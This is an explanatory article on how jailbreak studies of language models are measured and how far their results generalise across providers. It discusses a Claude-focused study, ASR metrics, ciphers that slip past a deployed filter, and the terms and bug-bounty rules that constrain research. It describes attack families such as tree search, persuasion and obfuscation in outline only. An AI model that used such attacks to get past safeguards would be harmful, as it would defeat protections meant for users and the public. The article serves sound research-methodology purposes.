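# Jailbreak Research on a Single Proprietary Provider: Testing Whether Attack Results Hold for Other Models

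## What a jailbreak study measures, and what it means for a result to generalise

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to comply with a request that its safeguards should have led it to refuse. Researchers measure how often such inputs work, usually as a percentage, which other people take as evidence of how safe a model is. Many of these studies test only one company's models, through that company's own interface, but state their conclusions as if they applied to language models in general. This is sometimes justified, but some results do not hold for another company's models.

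### Refusal, jailbreaks and prompt injection

A language model learns to refuse requests late in its training. Its developers first train it to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection drawn largely from the internet, after which it can continue almost any kind of document, including harmful ones. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes the usual next steps in its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems. In supervised fine-tuning, the developers train the model further on a smaller set of sample prompts paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare alternative answers, a separate model learns to predict which one they will prefer, and the developers adjust the chat model so that its answers score well on that prediction. Both steps make the model more useful and also teach it to decline certain requests. Teaching it to decline is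 called safety training.

A model's tendency to refuse harmful requests has gaps. It may refuse a plainly worded request, then answer the same request when someone sets it inside a role-play or puts it into code. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), a test suite from a consortium of companies and universities, therefore separates the hazard from the attack. The hazard is the kind of harm, such as violent crime or a breach of privacy, and the attack is the mechanism that gets the request past the safeguards. The same attack can be used for any hazard.

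Jailbreaks are easy to confuse with prompt injection. *SoK* (2026), a survey of injection attacks, defines a jailbreak by its goal and target, and an injection by how it works. A jailbreak works against the model's own safety training to get content that the model has learned to refuse. In an injection, the attacker's text overrides instructions from an application or a user, because the model fails to tell trusted instructions from untrusted input. Making a shop's support bot recommend a competitor is an injection, even though it breaks only the shop's rules and doesn't work against the model's safety training.

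The attacker's role usually differs too. In a jailbreak, the attacker is typically the user, who types the input. In indirect prompt injection, as *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes it, the attacker hides instructions in a web page, an email or a document, and an agent (a model that acts through software tools) reads them while working for someone else. The categories overlap, since hidden instructions can contain a jailbreak. But an injection study needs an application with instructions to override, while a jailbreak study can be done with just a model and a request it should refuse.

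### One study from start to finish

Suppose a team wants to know how well a role-play attack works on one company's model. The team writes 100 harmful requests on topics such as fraud, weapons and harassment, and first sends them without the role-play. The model answers 3 and refuses 97. The team needs this baseline because a request the model would have answered anyway is no evidence that the attack works.

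The attack then turns each request into a new prompt with the same aim. An attack is static if the team fixes the text in advance, and adaptive if the team, or a program working for it, revises the text in response to the model's replies. The team develops the attack on the source model and then tries it on the target model, which may be the same model. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) calls this a direct attack when the source and target are the same and a transfer attack when they differ.

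The target produces 100 responses, and a judge decides which of them count as successes. The judge can be a person, a rule that looks for certain phrases, or another language model. Here the judge marks 30 responses as successes, so the attack success rate (ASR) is 30%, and the attack has added 27 percentage points to the baseline.

Real studies have the same structure. Maple and colleagues sent eight models 264 plain requests, 24 for each of eleven hazards, both unaltered and transformed by known attacks. Across the eight models, a set of judge models rated 11.08% of responses unsafe without an attack and 18.65% with one. But three of the eight gave *fewer* unsafe responses under attack, perhaps because they recognised the attack or could not make sense of the transformed request, or perhaps because the judges misclassified the replies.

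An ASR is incomplete without its unit. If the invented team had tried each request five times and counted a request as a success when any attempt worked, the same 30% would describe requests, and the share of successful attempts could be anywhere from 6% to 30%. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the name is easy to misread, because ASRs reflect the share of attack *goals* achieved, not the share of attacks that worked. An ASR also needs a criterion of success. Some researchers count any response without an explicit refusal, others require a substantive attempt at an answer, and others require a response that fulfils the harmful aim. This choice can affect the ASR more than anything else does. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) measured a mean ASR of 96.0% for one class of attack with keyword matching and 2.7% with a model as judge.

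### Provider, model, snapshot and deployed system

In jailbreak research, "the model" can refer to several things. The provider is the company that develops a proprietary model and sells access to it. The model itself is a particular set of weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds to an input. Providers revise their models and may keep selling them under the same name, so careful researchers report which snapshot they tested, a dated version whose identifier should always refer to the same model. Customers use a deployed system, which consists of the model and the hidden instructions, filters and monitors between it and the user.

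Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two products with identical weights but different safeguards, shows how much a model and a deployed system can differ. Anthropic sent plainly harmful requests in seven languages, with no jailbreak, to the same model in two settings. Through the API, the interface programs use to send requests, and with no system prompt (the hidden instructions that precede a user's message), 94.67% of the responses were harmless. On the company's consumer service, with a near-final version of its system prompt, 99.53% were harmless. The failure rates were therefore 5.33% and 0.47%. The first is about eleven times the second, yet either could be reported in good faith as the failure rate of Fable 5.1. Both tests left out the additional safeguards that run in production.

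A product name can cover more than one model. Claude Fable 5, an earlier release, automatically routes certain higher-risk requests to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). A researcher who sends such a request to Fable 5 may be measuring Opus 4.8's response.

The form of access determines what a researcher can do with a target model. The developer of a proprietary model does not publish the weights, so outsiders can use the model only through an API or an app. Anyone the licence allows can download an open-weight model, run it, inspect its internals and keep an unchanged copy for later tests. They can also alter the model. NIST lists control over the weights as a separate attacker capability, which attackers can use to remove refusals through further training.

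The distinction between proprietary and open-weight applies to individual models, since one company can offer both. OpenAI and Google both sell proprietary models, and both have open-weight models among the eight that Maple and colleagues tested. None of the eight is proprietary. Maple and colleagues left proprietary models for later, partly to keep control over who retains the test prompts and partly because a provider's terms of service may prohibit adversarial testing.

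### Three things that can carry over

Suppose the invented team obtained its 30% on model A. Asking whether the result generalises to model B, from another provider, could mean any of three things. *Prompt transfer* means that attack text developed on one model also succeeds, unchanged, on another. *Method generalisation* means that the same procedure, run afresh against another model, succeeds there too, even if it produces different text. *Finding generalisation* means that a conclusion, such as a ranking of attacks or a trend over successive versions, holds for other models.

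The formal description in Chouldechova and colleagues clearly separates prompts from methods. They treat a jailbreaking method as a process that takes a source model, some prompts and a judge, and produces a set of transformations. Testing prompt transfer means applying the output from model A to model B, while testing the method means rerunning the process with B as the source model. The common word "transferable" blurs this distinction. NIST uses it for attacks that affect models other than the one they were found on, which doesn't specify whether the text or the procedure carries over.

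An example shows how far the three can come apart. On model A the role-play method succeeds on 30 of 100 requests. A second method, which encodes the request, succeeds on 10. The team's finding is that role-play beats encoding. Model B might then produce any of these results:

| What holds on model B | A's 30 successful role-play texts, reused unchanged | Role-play method, run afresh | Encoding method, run afresh |
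|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt transfer only | 24 of 30 | 4 of 100 | 12 of 100 |
| Method generalisation only (role-play) | 2 of 30 | 28 of 100 | 45 of 100 |
| Finding generalisation only | 1 of 30 | 6 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

Prompts found on A could work on B even if the method that found them fails on B. The method might search for good wordings using information that A's interface returns and B's does not, such as the probability of each word in a reply.

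The reverse case, where only the method carries over, can arise simply because the search has fitted the texts closely to A's behaviour. The ranking in that row may be reversed simply because B is better at reading encoded text. Maple and colleagues describe a capability threshold below which a model cannot interpret the disguised request and responds harmlessly for reasons unrelated to safety. Above the threshold, they say, the attack works unless safety training has covered the disguise. A ranking can also hold on a model that resists nearly every attack, as in the last row, where role-play still ranks first but rarely succeeds.

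An early study suggests how much a jailbreak's success rate can depend on the provider. *MASTERKEY* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested 85 jailbreak prompts already in circulation on four chatbot services, using 68,000 queries. It reported success rates of 21.12% on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and 7.13% on its GPT-4, but 0.63% on Microsoft's Bing Chat and 0.40% on Google's Bard.

This was very nearly a test of prompt transfer, but the wording was not identical across services because some prompts were written for OpenAI's products, and Deng and colleagues changed the product names to suit each service. The ranking of the services is more reliable than the exact rates, because the counts printed beside the percentages imply 1,700 attempts for each service and topic, while the stated design gives 4,250. Low rates for these 85 prompts also don't show how well new prompts developed against Bard by the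 same methods would have worked.

The figures also do not neatly separate one company's model from another's. Microsoft confirmed in March 2023 that Bing was running on GPT-4 (Fortune, 2023). Its statement, in Virtualization Review's *GPT-4, Powering New Bing, 'Surpasses ChatGPT in Its Advanced Reasoning Capabilities'* (2023), adds that it had "customized" the model for search. So success rates differed by a factor of about eleven between two services built on GPT-4. The cause could be Microsoft's customisation, its hidden instructions, its filters or some mixture, and it cannot be identified from success rates alone.

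The statement that 30 of 100 prompts succeeded on model A is what Chouldechova and colleagues call a descriptive claim. It covers only those requests, that configuration and that judge. An inferential claim extends to cases that were not observed, as when researchers use a drug trial to draw conclusions about patients who did not take part. An evaluative claim adds a judgement, for instance that one attack is better than another. To make an inferential claim, a researcher needs an estimand, the exact quantity that the success rate should estimate. It might be the probability that a single attempt produces a response meeting a specified criterion, when the request is drawn at random from a specified range of harmful requests and sent to a specified model snapshot under specified settings.

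The team's own definition of what a study must specify has three parts: the criterion of success, the distribution of requests, and the conditions of the attack. It doesn't include a distribution of models. Because the target stays fixed, even a perfect estimate would apply only to model A. The team could add requests, repeat its attempts and improve its judge indefinitely without learning anything about model B. Generalising from "this provider's model" to "language models" therefore needs a separate justification.

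## Reading a single-provider study: what it supports and what it does not

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested three Anthropic models: Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. It is a good case for asking how far results from one provider apply to other providers' models. The study is large, its judging is stricter than usual, and it gives enough raw counts for a reader to check the arithmetic.

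### The design and the main results

Franco started from 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories and 55 subcategories. An attacker model that ran on local hardware and had no working refusals turned them into jailbreaks. The study used four families of attack. In tree search, the attacker writes several versions of a prompt, drops the weak ones and uses the target's replies to develop the rest. In iterative refinement, it rewrites a prompt after each refusal. Persuasion rewords the request once, without feedback, for instance by appealing to authority. Static obfuscation applies one of six fixed transformations, such as an encoding.

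Every request went through one hosted gateway, a service that passes requests to models in a common format. A scoring model flagged apparent successes during the attack. Five judge models, each from a different vendor and none from Anthropic, then reviewed the flagged responses. A response counted as a jailbreak only if at least four judges classified it as harmful. The panel can still misclassify responses, and any success that the scoring model missed never reaches it.

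Only the tree search and persuasion attacks ran on all 7,826 requests for all three models, so the matched comparison uses those two. Each request counts as one attempt per attack, however many prompts the tree search tried, for a total of 15,652 attempts per model.

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, both attacks together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| ASR, tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
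| ASR, persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Share of attempts that drew any reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Tree search, answered attempts only | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Persuasion, answered attempts only | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

Fable 5 did best under every judging rule that Franco tried, from one vote in five to all five. Fable 5.1, the newest model, did worst when the rule required at least three votes. When one or two votes were enough, Opus 4.8 did slightly worse than Fable 5.1.

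The three models also have largely different weak spots. On the matched attacks, Opus 4.8 was most vulnerable to technical requests, with an ASR of 26.7% for phishing and ransomware and 21.9% for exploit development. No exploit development attack succeeded against either Fable model. Fable 5.1's worst subcategories were psychological manipulation, at 45.6%, and white-collar crime, at 31.7%. Fable 5 had few weak spots, but its 21.7% on misinformation was the highest of the three. An overall ASR of 8.19% is therefore a poor guide to how Fable 5.1 responds when someone asks for help manipulating a person.

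### Counting only the answered prompts

Fable 5 often returned empty replies. These cannot count as harmful, so a model that returns more of them gets a lower ASR even if it is just as easy to break when it does reply.

To separate these effects, Franco divided the confirmed jailbreaks by the number of answered attempts instead of all attempts. Under tree search, Fable 5 produced 393 jailbreaks in 7,826 attempts (5.02%). The published rates imply that it answered only about 4,035 of those attempts, which raises its rate to 9.74%. Opus 4.8 produced 667 jailbreaks in about 6,585 answered attempts (10.13%). The gap between the two models shrinks from 3.5 percentage points to 0.4, so most of Fable 5's apparent advantage under tree search came from not replying.

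Empty replies explain much less of the gap under persuasion. Opus 4.8's rate is about seven times Fable 5's across all attempts, and still more than four times across answered attempts only. Compared with Fable 5.1's rate, it is about 18 times as high across all attempts and about 14 times as high across answered ones. Here the models do seem to differ in how they handle the prompts they answer.

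The study's discussion of limitations describes the gap between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 under tree search, among answered prompts, as exactly zero. But its results give 9.74% and 12.07%, a modest gap of 2.33 percentage points.

The adjusted rates need care because each model answered a different set of prompts. If Fable 5 tended to leave the most blatant requests unanswered, the prompts it did answer aren't comparable with the larger set that Opus 4.8 answered. Comparing the models only on prompts that all of them answered would be fairer. An empty reply could come from the model, a filter in front of it or the gateway, and readers can't tell which from the missing text. The unadjusted rate is the better measure of how often a product gives out harmful material, since an empty reply harms nobody.

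### How much models from one company differ

If a team had tested only Fable 5 and reported that one-shot persuasion succeeds on 0.42% of requests to Anthropic's models, its figure would have been too low by a factor of seven for Opus 4.8 and a factor of eighteen for Fable 5.1. The study's main lesson for readers of single-provider work is that results vary widely within one company, so one model's results don't represent even the company's other models.

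Comparisons between attacks carry over only partly from one model to another. Tree search, the more resource-intensive attack, beat persuasion on all three models, but it won by a factor of twelve on Fable 5 and only narrowly on Fable 5.1.

OpenAI's models show a similar spread. In *Involuntary In-Context Learning*, Polyakov and Kuznetsov (2026) tested ten OpenAI models with an attack they had developed on GPT-5.4, making 154 to 175 attempts on each. The attack never worked on six of the models, and it worked in 1.7% to 14.9% of attempts on the other four. GPT-4.1's 14.9% is clearly different from zero, but GPT-5.4's 1.7% is only three successes in 172 attempts, which is hard to distinguish from none in 175. Polyakov and Kuznetsov describe the six models' resistance as "absolute rather than statistical", but they made too few attempts to establish that.

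The success of an individual prompt also varies from model to model. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) covers 3,212 prompts and twelve closely related models. Only 151 prompts (4.7%) worked at least nine times in ten on every model, and another 215 (6.7%) worked at most one time in ten on every model. The remaining 89% or so were either unreliable or worked on some models and not on others. A prompt that worked reliably on one model carried over more often to models with the same base model than to the rest. Results from a model with the same base are therefore more informative than results from an unrelated model, but the model in question still needs to be tested.

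### What else differed between the tests

Franco tested Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together, then tested Fable 5.1 some months later with a stronger attacker model that had since become available. Fable 5.1's higher rates could therefore reflect a better attacker, a weaker target or both. The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 doesn't have this problem.

According to Franco, the new attacker cannot explain the whole change. A better attacker should raise success rates by roughly the same factor for every attack, but the increase was far larger under persuasion than under tree search. A better attacker also shouldn't make any target look safer, yet the success rate for child-safety requests under tree search fell from 10.17% on Fable 5 to 5.49% on Fable 5.1.

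Neither argument is conclusive. Persuasion gives the attacker one try and no feedback, so the result depends heavily on how well the attacker writes, whereas tree search lets a weaker attacker recover from a bad first draft. An attacker that writes better might therefore gain the most under persuasion, where Fable 5.1 looks worst.

The fall on child-safety requests may be separately explained by the scoring model for tree search, which also changed in the second round. The judges confirmed 93.8% of the tree-search responses that the new scorer flagged, compared with 59.9% for Fable 5 in the first round. The new scorer may have flagged only the clearer cases and missed others. Franco defends the direction of the change but not its size, and notes that a rerun of Fable 5 with the newer attacker would settle the matter, but that rerun has not happened.

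Two of the four attack campaigns are incomplete. Iterative refinement covered 38 of the 55 subcategories for Opus 4.8 and 27 for Fable 5 before a software fault stopped it. Franco abandoned it for Fable 5.1 because of the cost, and never ran static obfuscation on that model. The study prominently reports 1,315 confirmed jailbreaks for Opus 4.8, 620 for Fable 5 and 1,282 for Fable 5.1, but these totals are not comparable because Fable 5.1 was tested against half as many families of attack.

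The study also had no large human audit, but Franco read small samples and found no systematic over-counting. The judges' ratings differed considerably, with the most lenient judge classifying 66.5% of flagged responses as harmful and the strictest 20.0%.

The gateway's effect on the results is also unknown. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025), which also reached its models through a cloud service, lists this kind of access as a limitation because providers may add safety layers at the API that the underlying model lacks. If Fable 5's routing of higher-risk requests to Opus 4.8 was active, some answers in Fable 5's column could have come from Opus 4.8. Such routing was probably uncommon for exploit development, at least, since Fable 5 scored zero there and Opus 4.8 scored 21.9%.

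### Which conclusions the data support

The conclusions that a reader might take from the study differ greatly in how much they need from the evidence.

| Kind of claim | Example | Support in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Existence proof | An automated attacker can get harmful answers from each of these models without a human expert | Strong |
| These three models | Fable 5 had a lower ASR than Opus 4.8 on these requests | Strong |
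| These three models | Fable 5.1 resists persuasion less well than Fable 5 | Likely, but the size is uncertain |
| Anthropic | A newer Anthropic model is not always more robust | Likely, for the same reason |
| Anthropic | Anthropic's models as a group have a typical ASR of about 5% | None |
| Frontier models in general | Static obfuscation no longer works | None beyond the two models tested |

One genuine case is enough to prove that Fable 5 can be jailbroken, and even if the judges had been wrong about nine in ten of its confirmed jailbreaks, about 60 would remain. Showing that Fable 5 had a lower ASR than Opus 4.8 takes more evidence, which the study provides. It used the same requests and attacker for both models, and Fable 5 had the lower ASR under every judging rule. The answered-prompts calculation changes the explanation for that difference, but not the difference itself.

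Claims about Anthropic are harder to support. One real regression is enough to show that newer models are not always safer, so that claim depends on the comparison between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The study gives less support for a company-wide average, because Franco chose the three models instead of sampling them from everything Anthropic sells. Their rates range from 2.72% to 8.19%, so the mean describes none of them well.

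The broadest conclusions concern frontier models in general, the most capable ones at a given time. Franco concludes that "obfuscation alone is no longer a viable attack against frontier models". The evidence comes from testing six fixed transformations on two Anthropic models, with an attack success rate of 0.17% on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. These results are strong evidence about those transformations and those two models, but they provide no information about models from Google or OpenAI, whose safety training may cover different disguises. The subtitle and abstract name Anthropic, but the list of limitations, though long and candid, omits the fact that all the targets come from one company.

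The study also concludes that the best frontier models remain "reliably breakable". Even for Opus 4.8, this depends on the measure. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports no universal jailbreak for that model, meaning that no single jailbreak had an ASR above 75% in any area of misuse. These results can both be true, because an attacker who writes a new prompt for each request may succeed on 8.52% of requests without finding one prompt that works on most of them.

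### The case for studying one provider

A study of one provider can refute a general safety claim, because a single exception disproves a claim about all models. One such claim is that a jailbroken model would be of limited use to an attacker. A developer might assume this because some earlier research found that complex jailbreaks make a model worse at the task it then performs, a loss known as the jailbreak tax.

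In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested whether 28 jailbreaks reduced the capabilities of five Claude models. They measured accuracy on harmless science questions, mostly in biology, with and without each jailbreak. Haiku 4.5, the least capable of the five, lost 33.1% of its benchmark performance on average. Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort lost 7.7%, and the strongest attack reduced its performance by only 2%.

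Zhu and colleagues therefore advise developers not to count on the jailbreak tax in safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough to release. Results from one company can justify this advice for all frontier models, because one capable model that keeps its abilities when jailbroken is enough to make it unsafe to assume the tax applies in general. Another provider could still test its own model and show that it loses more ability.

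An attack's failure on one provider's model, by contrast, doesn't support claims about other providers' models. Work at Anthropic even gives reason for caution about dismissing static obfuscation on the company's own systems. Zhu and colleagues found that some complex ciphers got 52% to 92% of harmful prompts past Anthropic's deployed filter, though the ciphers also reduced the model's performance by about a third. A prompt that gets past the filter doesn't necessarily produce a harmful answer, so this doesn't contradict the 0.17% and 0.04% figures. But it does make six transformations a narrow basis for concluding that static obfuscation no longer works.

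Another reason to stay with one provider is that a fixed budget allows a more thorough search when it covers fewer models, and thoroughness can change the result a great deal. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, expert-guided search found roughly ten times as many universal jailbreaks as random search on the two models where it found any. In a study that covers many models but searches each one only briefly, a model could easily look robust because too little searching was done.

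Studying one provider in depth also helps explain why an attack works. Polyakov and Kuznetsov used 1,550 of their 3,479 attempts to vary one component of their attack at a time on GPT-5.4. Changing the order of the examples in the prompt moved the success rate from 6% to 76%, while changing the setting that controls randomness in the replies made no significant difference. Dividing those 1,550 attempts among ten providers would have given each one 155, enough for three of the 50-attempt conditions they used.

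Repeated testing of one provider's models also reveals regressions, but only if the intermediate versions are included. Comparing only Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 would show the ASR rising from 5.76% to 8.19% but miss the fall to 2.72% in between. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) reports the same problem for the security of code that models write. In three model families, the gap between working code and secure code widened in intermediate versions, though it was narrower in the newest version than in the first.

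Regressions in jailbreak resistance also occur outside Anthropic. In *Evolving Security in LLMs*, Wei, Shang and Bai (2026) ran four attacks on older models, including two sizes each of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. Llama 3.1 had a higher attack success rate than the similarly sized Llama 2 model in seven of eight comparisons. This supports the claim that newer models are not always safer, but gives no reason to expect a regression in any particular release.

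### How other single-provider studies word their claims

Polyakov and Kuznetsov list testing only one provider as their first limitation. They write that whether their attack works on models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and others "remains unknown", and their title names GPT-5.4. This narrow scope fits their evidence well, but their introduction and conclusion present the attack as exploiting a tension in large language models generally.

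Zhu and colleagues also name their single model family as a limitation, but they "expect the general trends to hold across other families". They offer some grounds for this. Much of the jailbreak tax in their data came from weaker models failing to decode ciphers that stronger models could read. For example, Opus 4.5 decoded several that Haiku 4.5 could not. This mechanism doesn't seem specific to Claude, so it is reasonable to expect capable models from other companies to behave similarly. The expectation is still untested, and it is weaker for non-cipher jailbreaks, whose mechanisms Zhu and colleagues leave to future work.

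A prediction like this is more useful when the researcher says how to test it. In *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) drew their main results from one open-weight OpenAI model, GPT-OSS-20B. They propose checking whether the failures they found in that model predict failures in Claude, Gemini, Llama and OpenAI's proprietary models, under comparable policies and budgets.

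## What keeps researchers from testing many proprietary models

Each provider has its own contract, its own way of enforcing that contract and its own prices. A team that wants to repeat an attack on three more companies' models has to deal with these separately for each company, so the comparison takes more work than it might seem.

### What the terms allow

Providers usually set out their rules in two documents, as Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. The usage policy states what people may do with the company's models, and the terms of service contractually bind customers to that policy. A provider can therefore respond to a prohibited prompt by closing the account or taking legal action.

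OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective 20 November 2026, prohibit "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards". Both prohibitions also appear in an earlier version on the website of the software company Databricks. OpenAI permits "model evaluation and benchmarking" but doesn't define where benchmarking ends and unsolicited safety testing begins. A team that sends 100 plainly worded harmful requests to measure a baseline could be doing either. Adding a jailbreak makes the work much more clearly prohibited. OpenAI can grant exceptions case by case, but each applies only to the approved partner, use and conditions.

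OpenAI's API contract adds some financial risk. The May 2025 version forbids customers to bypass "any protective measures or safety mitigations". The contract normally protects both sides from claims for indirect losses, but a customer who breaches this rule loses that protection. A separate clause still caps most claims at what the customer paid over the previous twelve months, which is probably a modest sum for a research account. Even so, a university's lawyers may hesitate to approve a study that deliberately breaches a contract.

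Anthropic's *Usage Policy* mentions jailbreaking by name and forbids users to bypass the company's guardrails by instructing a model to produce harmful outputs "without prior authorization from Anthropic". The policy's rules on hacking expressly exempt security research on systems that the researcher owns or has permission to test. The rule on jailbreaking has no exemption for research, so researchers would need Anthropic's authorisation.

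Two other Anthropic rules affect jailbreak studies. Users may not use Claude to get around the guardrails of other companies' services, which appears to rule out using it as the attacker model in a test of, say, Gemini. They also need permission to train any AI model on Claude's outputs, which would include a judge model trained on its responses in a jailbreak study.

The best available comparison for Google and xAI is somewhat older. In *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as they stood in November 2025. All five companies prohibited platform abuse, a category that often included breaching guardrails. Google's rules were the hardest to determine because they were spread across terms for the Gemini API, wider terms for all Google APIs and a separate policy on generative AI. Davidson and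 colleagues conclude that research on breaching guardrails would be prohibited, but they don't break this down by provider. This is their own reading of the terms, and they report no court ruling on it. Vague terms leave researchers unsure whether a study is allowed, and the company can decide later.

Going through a hosted gateway, as Franco did, doesn't remove the need for permission. OpenRouter, one such gateway, says on its help page *Red Teaming* that customers need prior approval for any jailbreaking because most providers' terms don't support it. Researchers have to describe the study, the models, the types of attack and the timeline, then wait about five business days for a decision, and they may be refused. Testing without approval can lead to a ban from one provider's models or from the whole platform. A platform ban is worse for a study of several providers, because the team loses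 every target at once. From 20 November, gateways will also need OpenAI's approval before they offer its models.

Consumer apps are even less practical to test. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover ChatGPT for individuals, prohibit users from bypassing safety measures or extracting output automatically. To test the app as ordinary people use it, a team would have to type prompts by hand, which is hardly feasible for thousands of attempts.

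The companies don't necessarily object to attack testing itself. OpenAI's developer guide *Red teaming* describes tools for attacking a customer's own software before release. Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would, and in the guide OpenAI allows it for code and other assets that the customer owns or has express permission to test. An outside researcher who studies GPT itself doesn't own the model or have that permission.

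### Research credits and bug bounties

Both OpenAI and Anthropic give free API credits to outside researchers, but the credits don't come with permission to jailbreak. Anthropic offers $1,000 in credits for safety and alignment work on its standard models (*What is the External Researcher Access Program?*, 2026). Recipients remain subject to the usage policy, and Anthropic's enforcement team acts when an organisation's prompts reach certain "violation rate thresholds". A jailbreak study would reach such a threshold because it consists almost entirely of violating prompts.

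The same help page gives jailbreak researchers two other routes. A researcher who already works closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that person to start an internal approval process. If it succeeds, Anthropic labels the account accordingly. Everyone else can apply to the bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws.

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) solves the problem of permission and largely solves the problem of cost. Accepted participants get free access to a copy of the newest model and its filters, and can earn up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak. But the conditions suit bug-hunting much better than research. Anthropic chooses the test questions, which concern biological threats, and participants sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may reveal that the programme exists and that they took part, but they need Anthropic's consent to publish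 the questions, details of the filters, information about the models or any jailbreak, even one that the company has already fixed.

OpenAI's schemes have similar limits. OpenAI reviews applications for research credits four times a year and may take another four weeks to issue them. The credits expire after twelve months, and recipients must still follow its usage policies. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak to get answers to five biosafety questions without triggering moderation, and its non-disclosure agreement covered all prompts, responses, findings and communications. Its successor, described in OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty*, covers GPT-5.6 and also requires a non-disclosure agreement. Because the scope changes to the newest model, the programme is poorly suited to comparing versions.

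OpenAI also has a more general bounty, the *Safety Bug Bounty*, but it doesn't cover most jailbreaks. It excludes "general content-policy bypasses without demonstrable safety or abuse impact", such as getting a model to use rude language. OpenAI instead runs occasional private campaigns on particular kinds of harm, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*.

These schemes mainly reward a single striking success. To measure how well results generalise, a researcher also needs to record failures, test every provider with the same requests, and be free to publish the rates. Even a team that joined both companies' biological-threat bounties would have answers to two different sets of questions and no right to publish either set of results.

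### Suspensions and the safe-harbour proposal

Some researchers test without permission, and what happens to them is poorly documented. Longpre and colleagues report that companies had suspended researchers' accounts during good-faith work without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. They cite one published account of this and otherwise rely on informal discussions among themselves and colleagues, so it is uncertain how common suspensions are. The problem does seem to recur, since OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* has an entry for people who think the company banned their account because of their research.

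A suspension can do more than end one study, because the researcher may depend on the same models for unrelated work. Anthropic forbids banned users from returning through a new account or someone else's. OpenAI's API contract allows it to suspend a customer without notice where reasonably necessary. Anthropic can also throttle an account without closing it, which can leave gaps in the data.

The uncertainty affects even researchers who have never been suspended. According to Longpre and colleagues, many wait to see what others can do without being penalized and then do the same. Some share findings only with close contacts, and some test milder attacks than the ones they consider most important. These effects are hard to measure because there is no record of the studies researchers decided not to run.

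But the terms have not stopped jailbreak research, as the studies by Deng and colleagues and by Polyakov and Kuznetsov show. The terms can be seen as a risk that some teams accept and others don't. A doctoral student with one account, or a laboratory with military funding, may judge that risk differently from a security company. Davidson and colleagues note that OpenAI's separate restriction on national-security uses could exclude military-funded projects unless OpenAI approves them.

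In March 2024 Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies commit to a safe harbour, meaning advance protection for people who follow agreed rules. The legal safe harbour would protect good-faith researchers from legal action if they followed the company's policy on disclosing flaws. The technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from moderation and suspension. Both are necessary because legal protection is of little use to a researcher whose account the company has closed.

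The proposal takes its definition of good faith from the US Department of Justice. Researchers must test solely to find or fix flaws, take care to avoid harm and use the results mainly to improve safety. Longpre and colleagues extend this from security flaws to any behaviour that a company's usage policy disallows. They also cite the department's guideline that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security researchers. That precedent is useful but narrow, because most jailbreak researchers worry less about criminal charges than about a company suing them or closing their accounts.

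The hard part is deciding who counts as a researcher. Longpre and colleagues suggest that companies delegate this decision to trusted universities or non-profit organisations, which would authorise individual accounts. Alternatively, a company could make the decision itself but give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal.

By late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had adopted parts of this arrangement. OpenAI accepts appeals against suspensions. Anthropic can label an approved researcher's account, which is close to a technical safe harbour, but researchers have to go through its own employees to get the label. Longpre and colleagues had warned about this sort of favouritism, reporting a strong impression that knowing people at OpenAI made it easier to get into its programmes. Neither company's usage policy contains a general exemption for good-faith jailbreak research. Anthropic's *Exceptions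 to our Usage Policy* (2026) describes tailored terms only for government customers.

Davidson and colleagues have since proposed a related measure, a standard "Research Use" addendum to providers' terms, modelled on academic software licences. It would permit genuine research under ethical oversight, including on sensitive topics. A shared text would be especially useful for studies of several providers, since a team could design one protocol that satisfied all of them.

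### Who can get access

Some researchers can't get access because of the country they are in, even if they are willing to pay and follow the rules. Anthropic provides no API access where Claude is not officially available, even through its research programme, and forbids others to supply it there. OpenAI excludes countries under a US embargo and people it can't legally deal with under trade law. It also ties research credits to the institution named in the application, so a researcher who moves to another university has to apply again.

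Some model versions are available only to selected customers. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* gives vetted institutions a less restricted service for biological research if they already have a service agreement and suitable security controls. Anthropic adjusts safeguards for users approved through its verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. By offering these programmes, both companies acknowledge that their standard safeguards obstruct some legitimate work.

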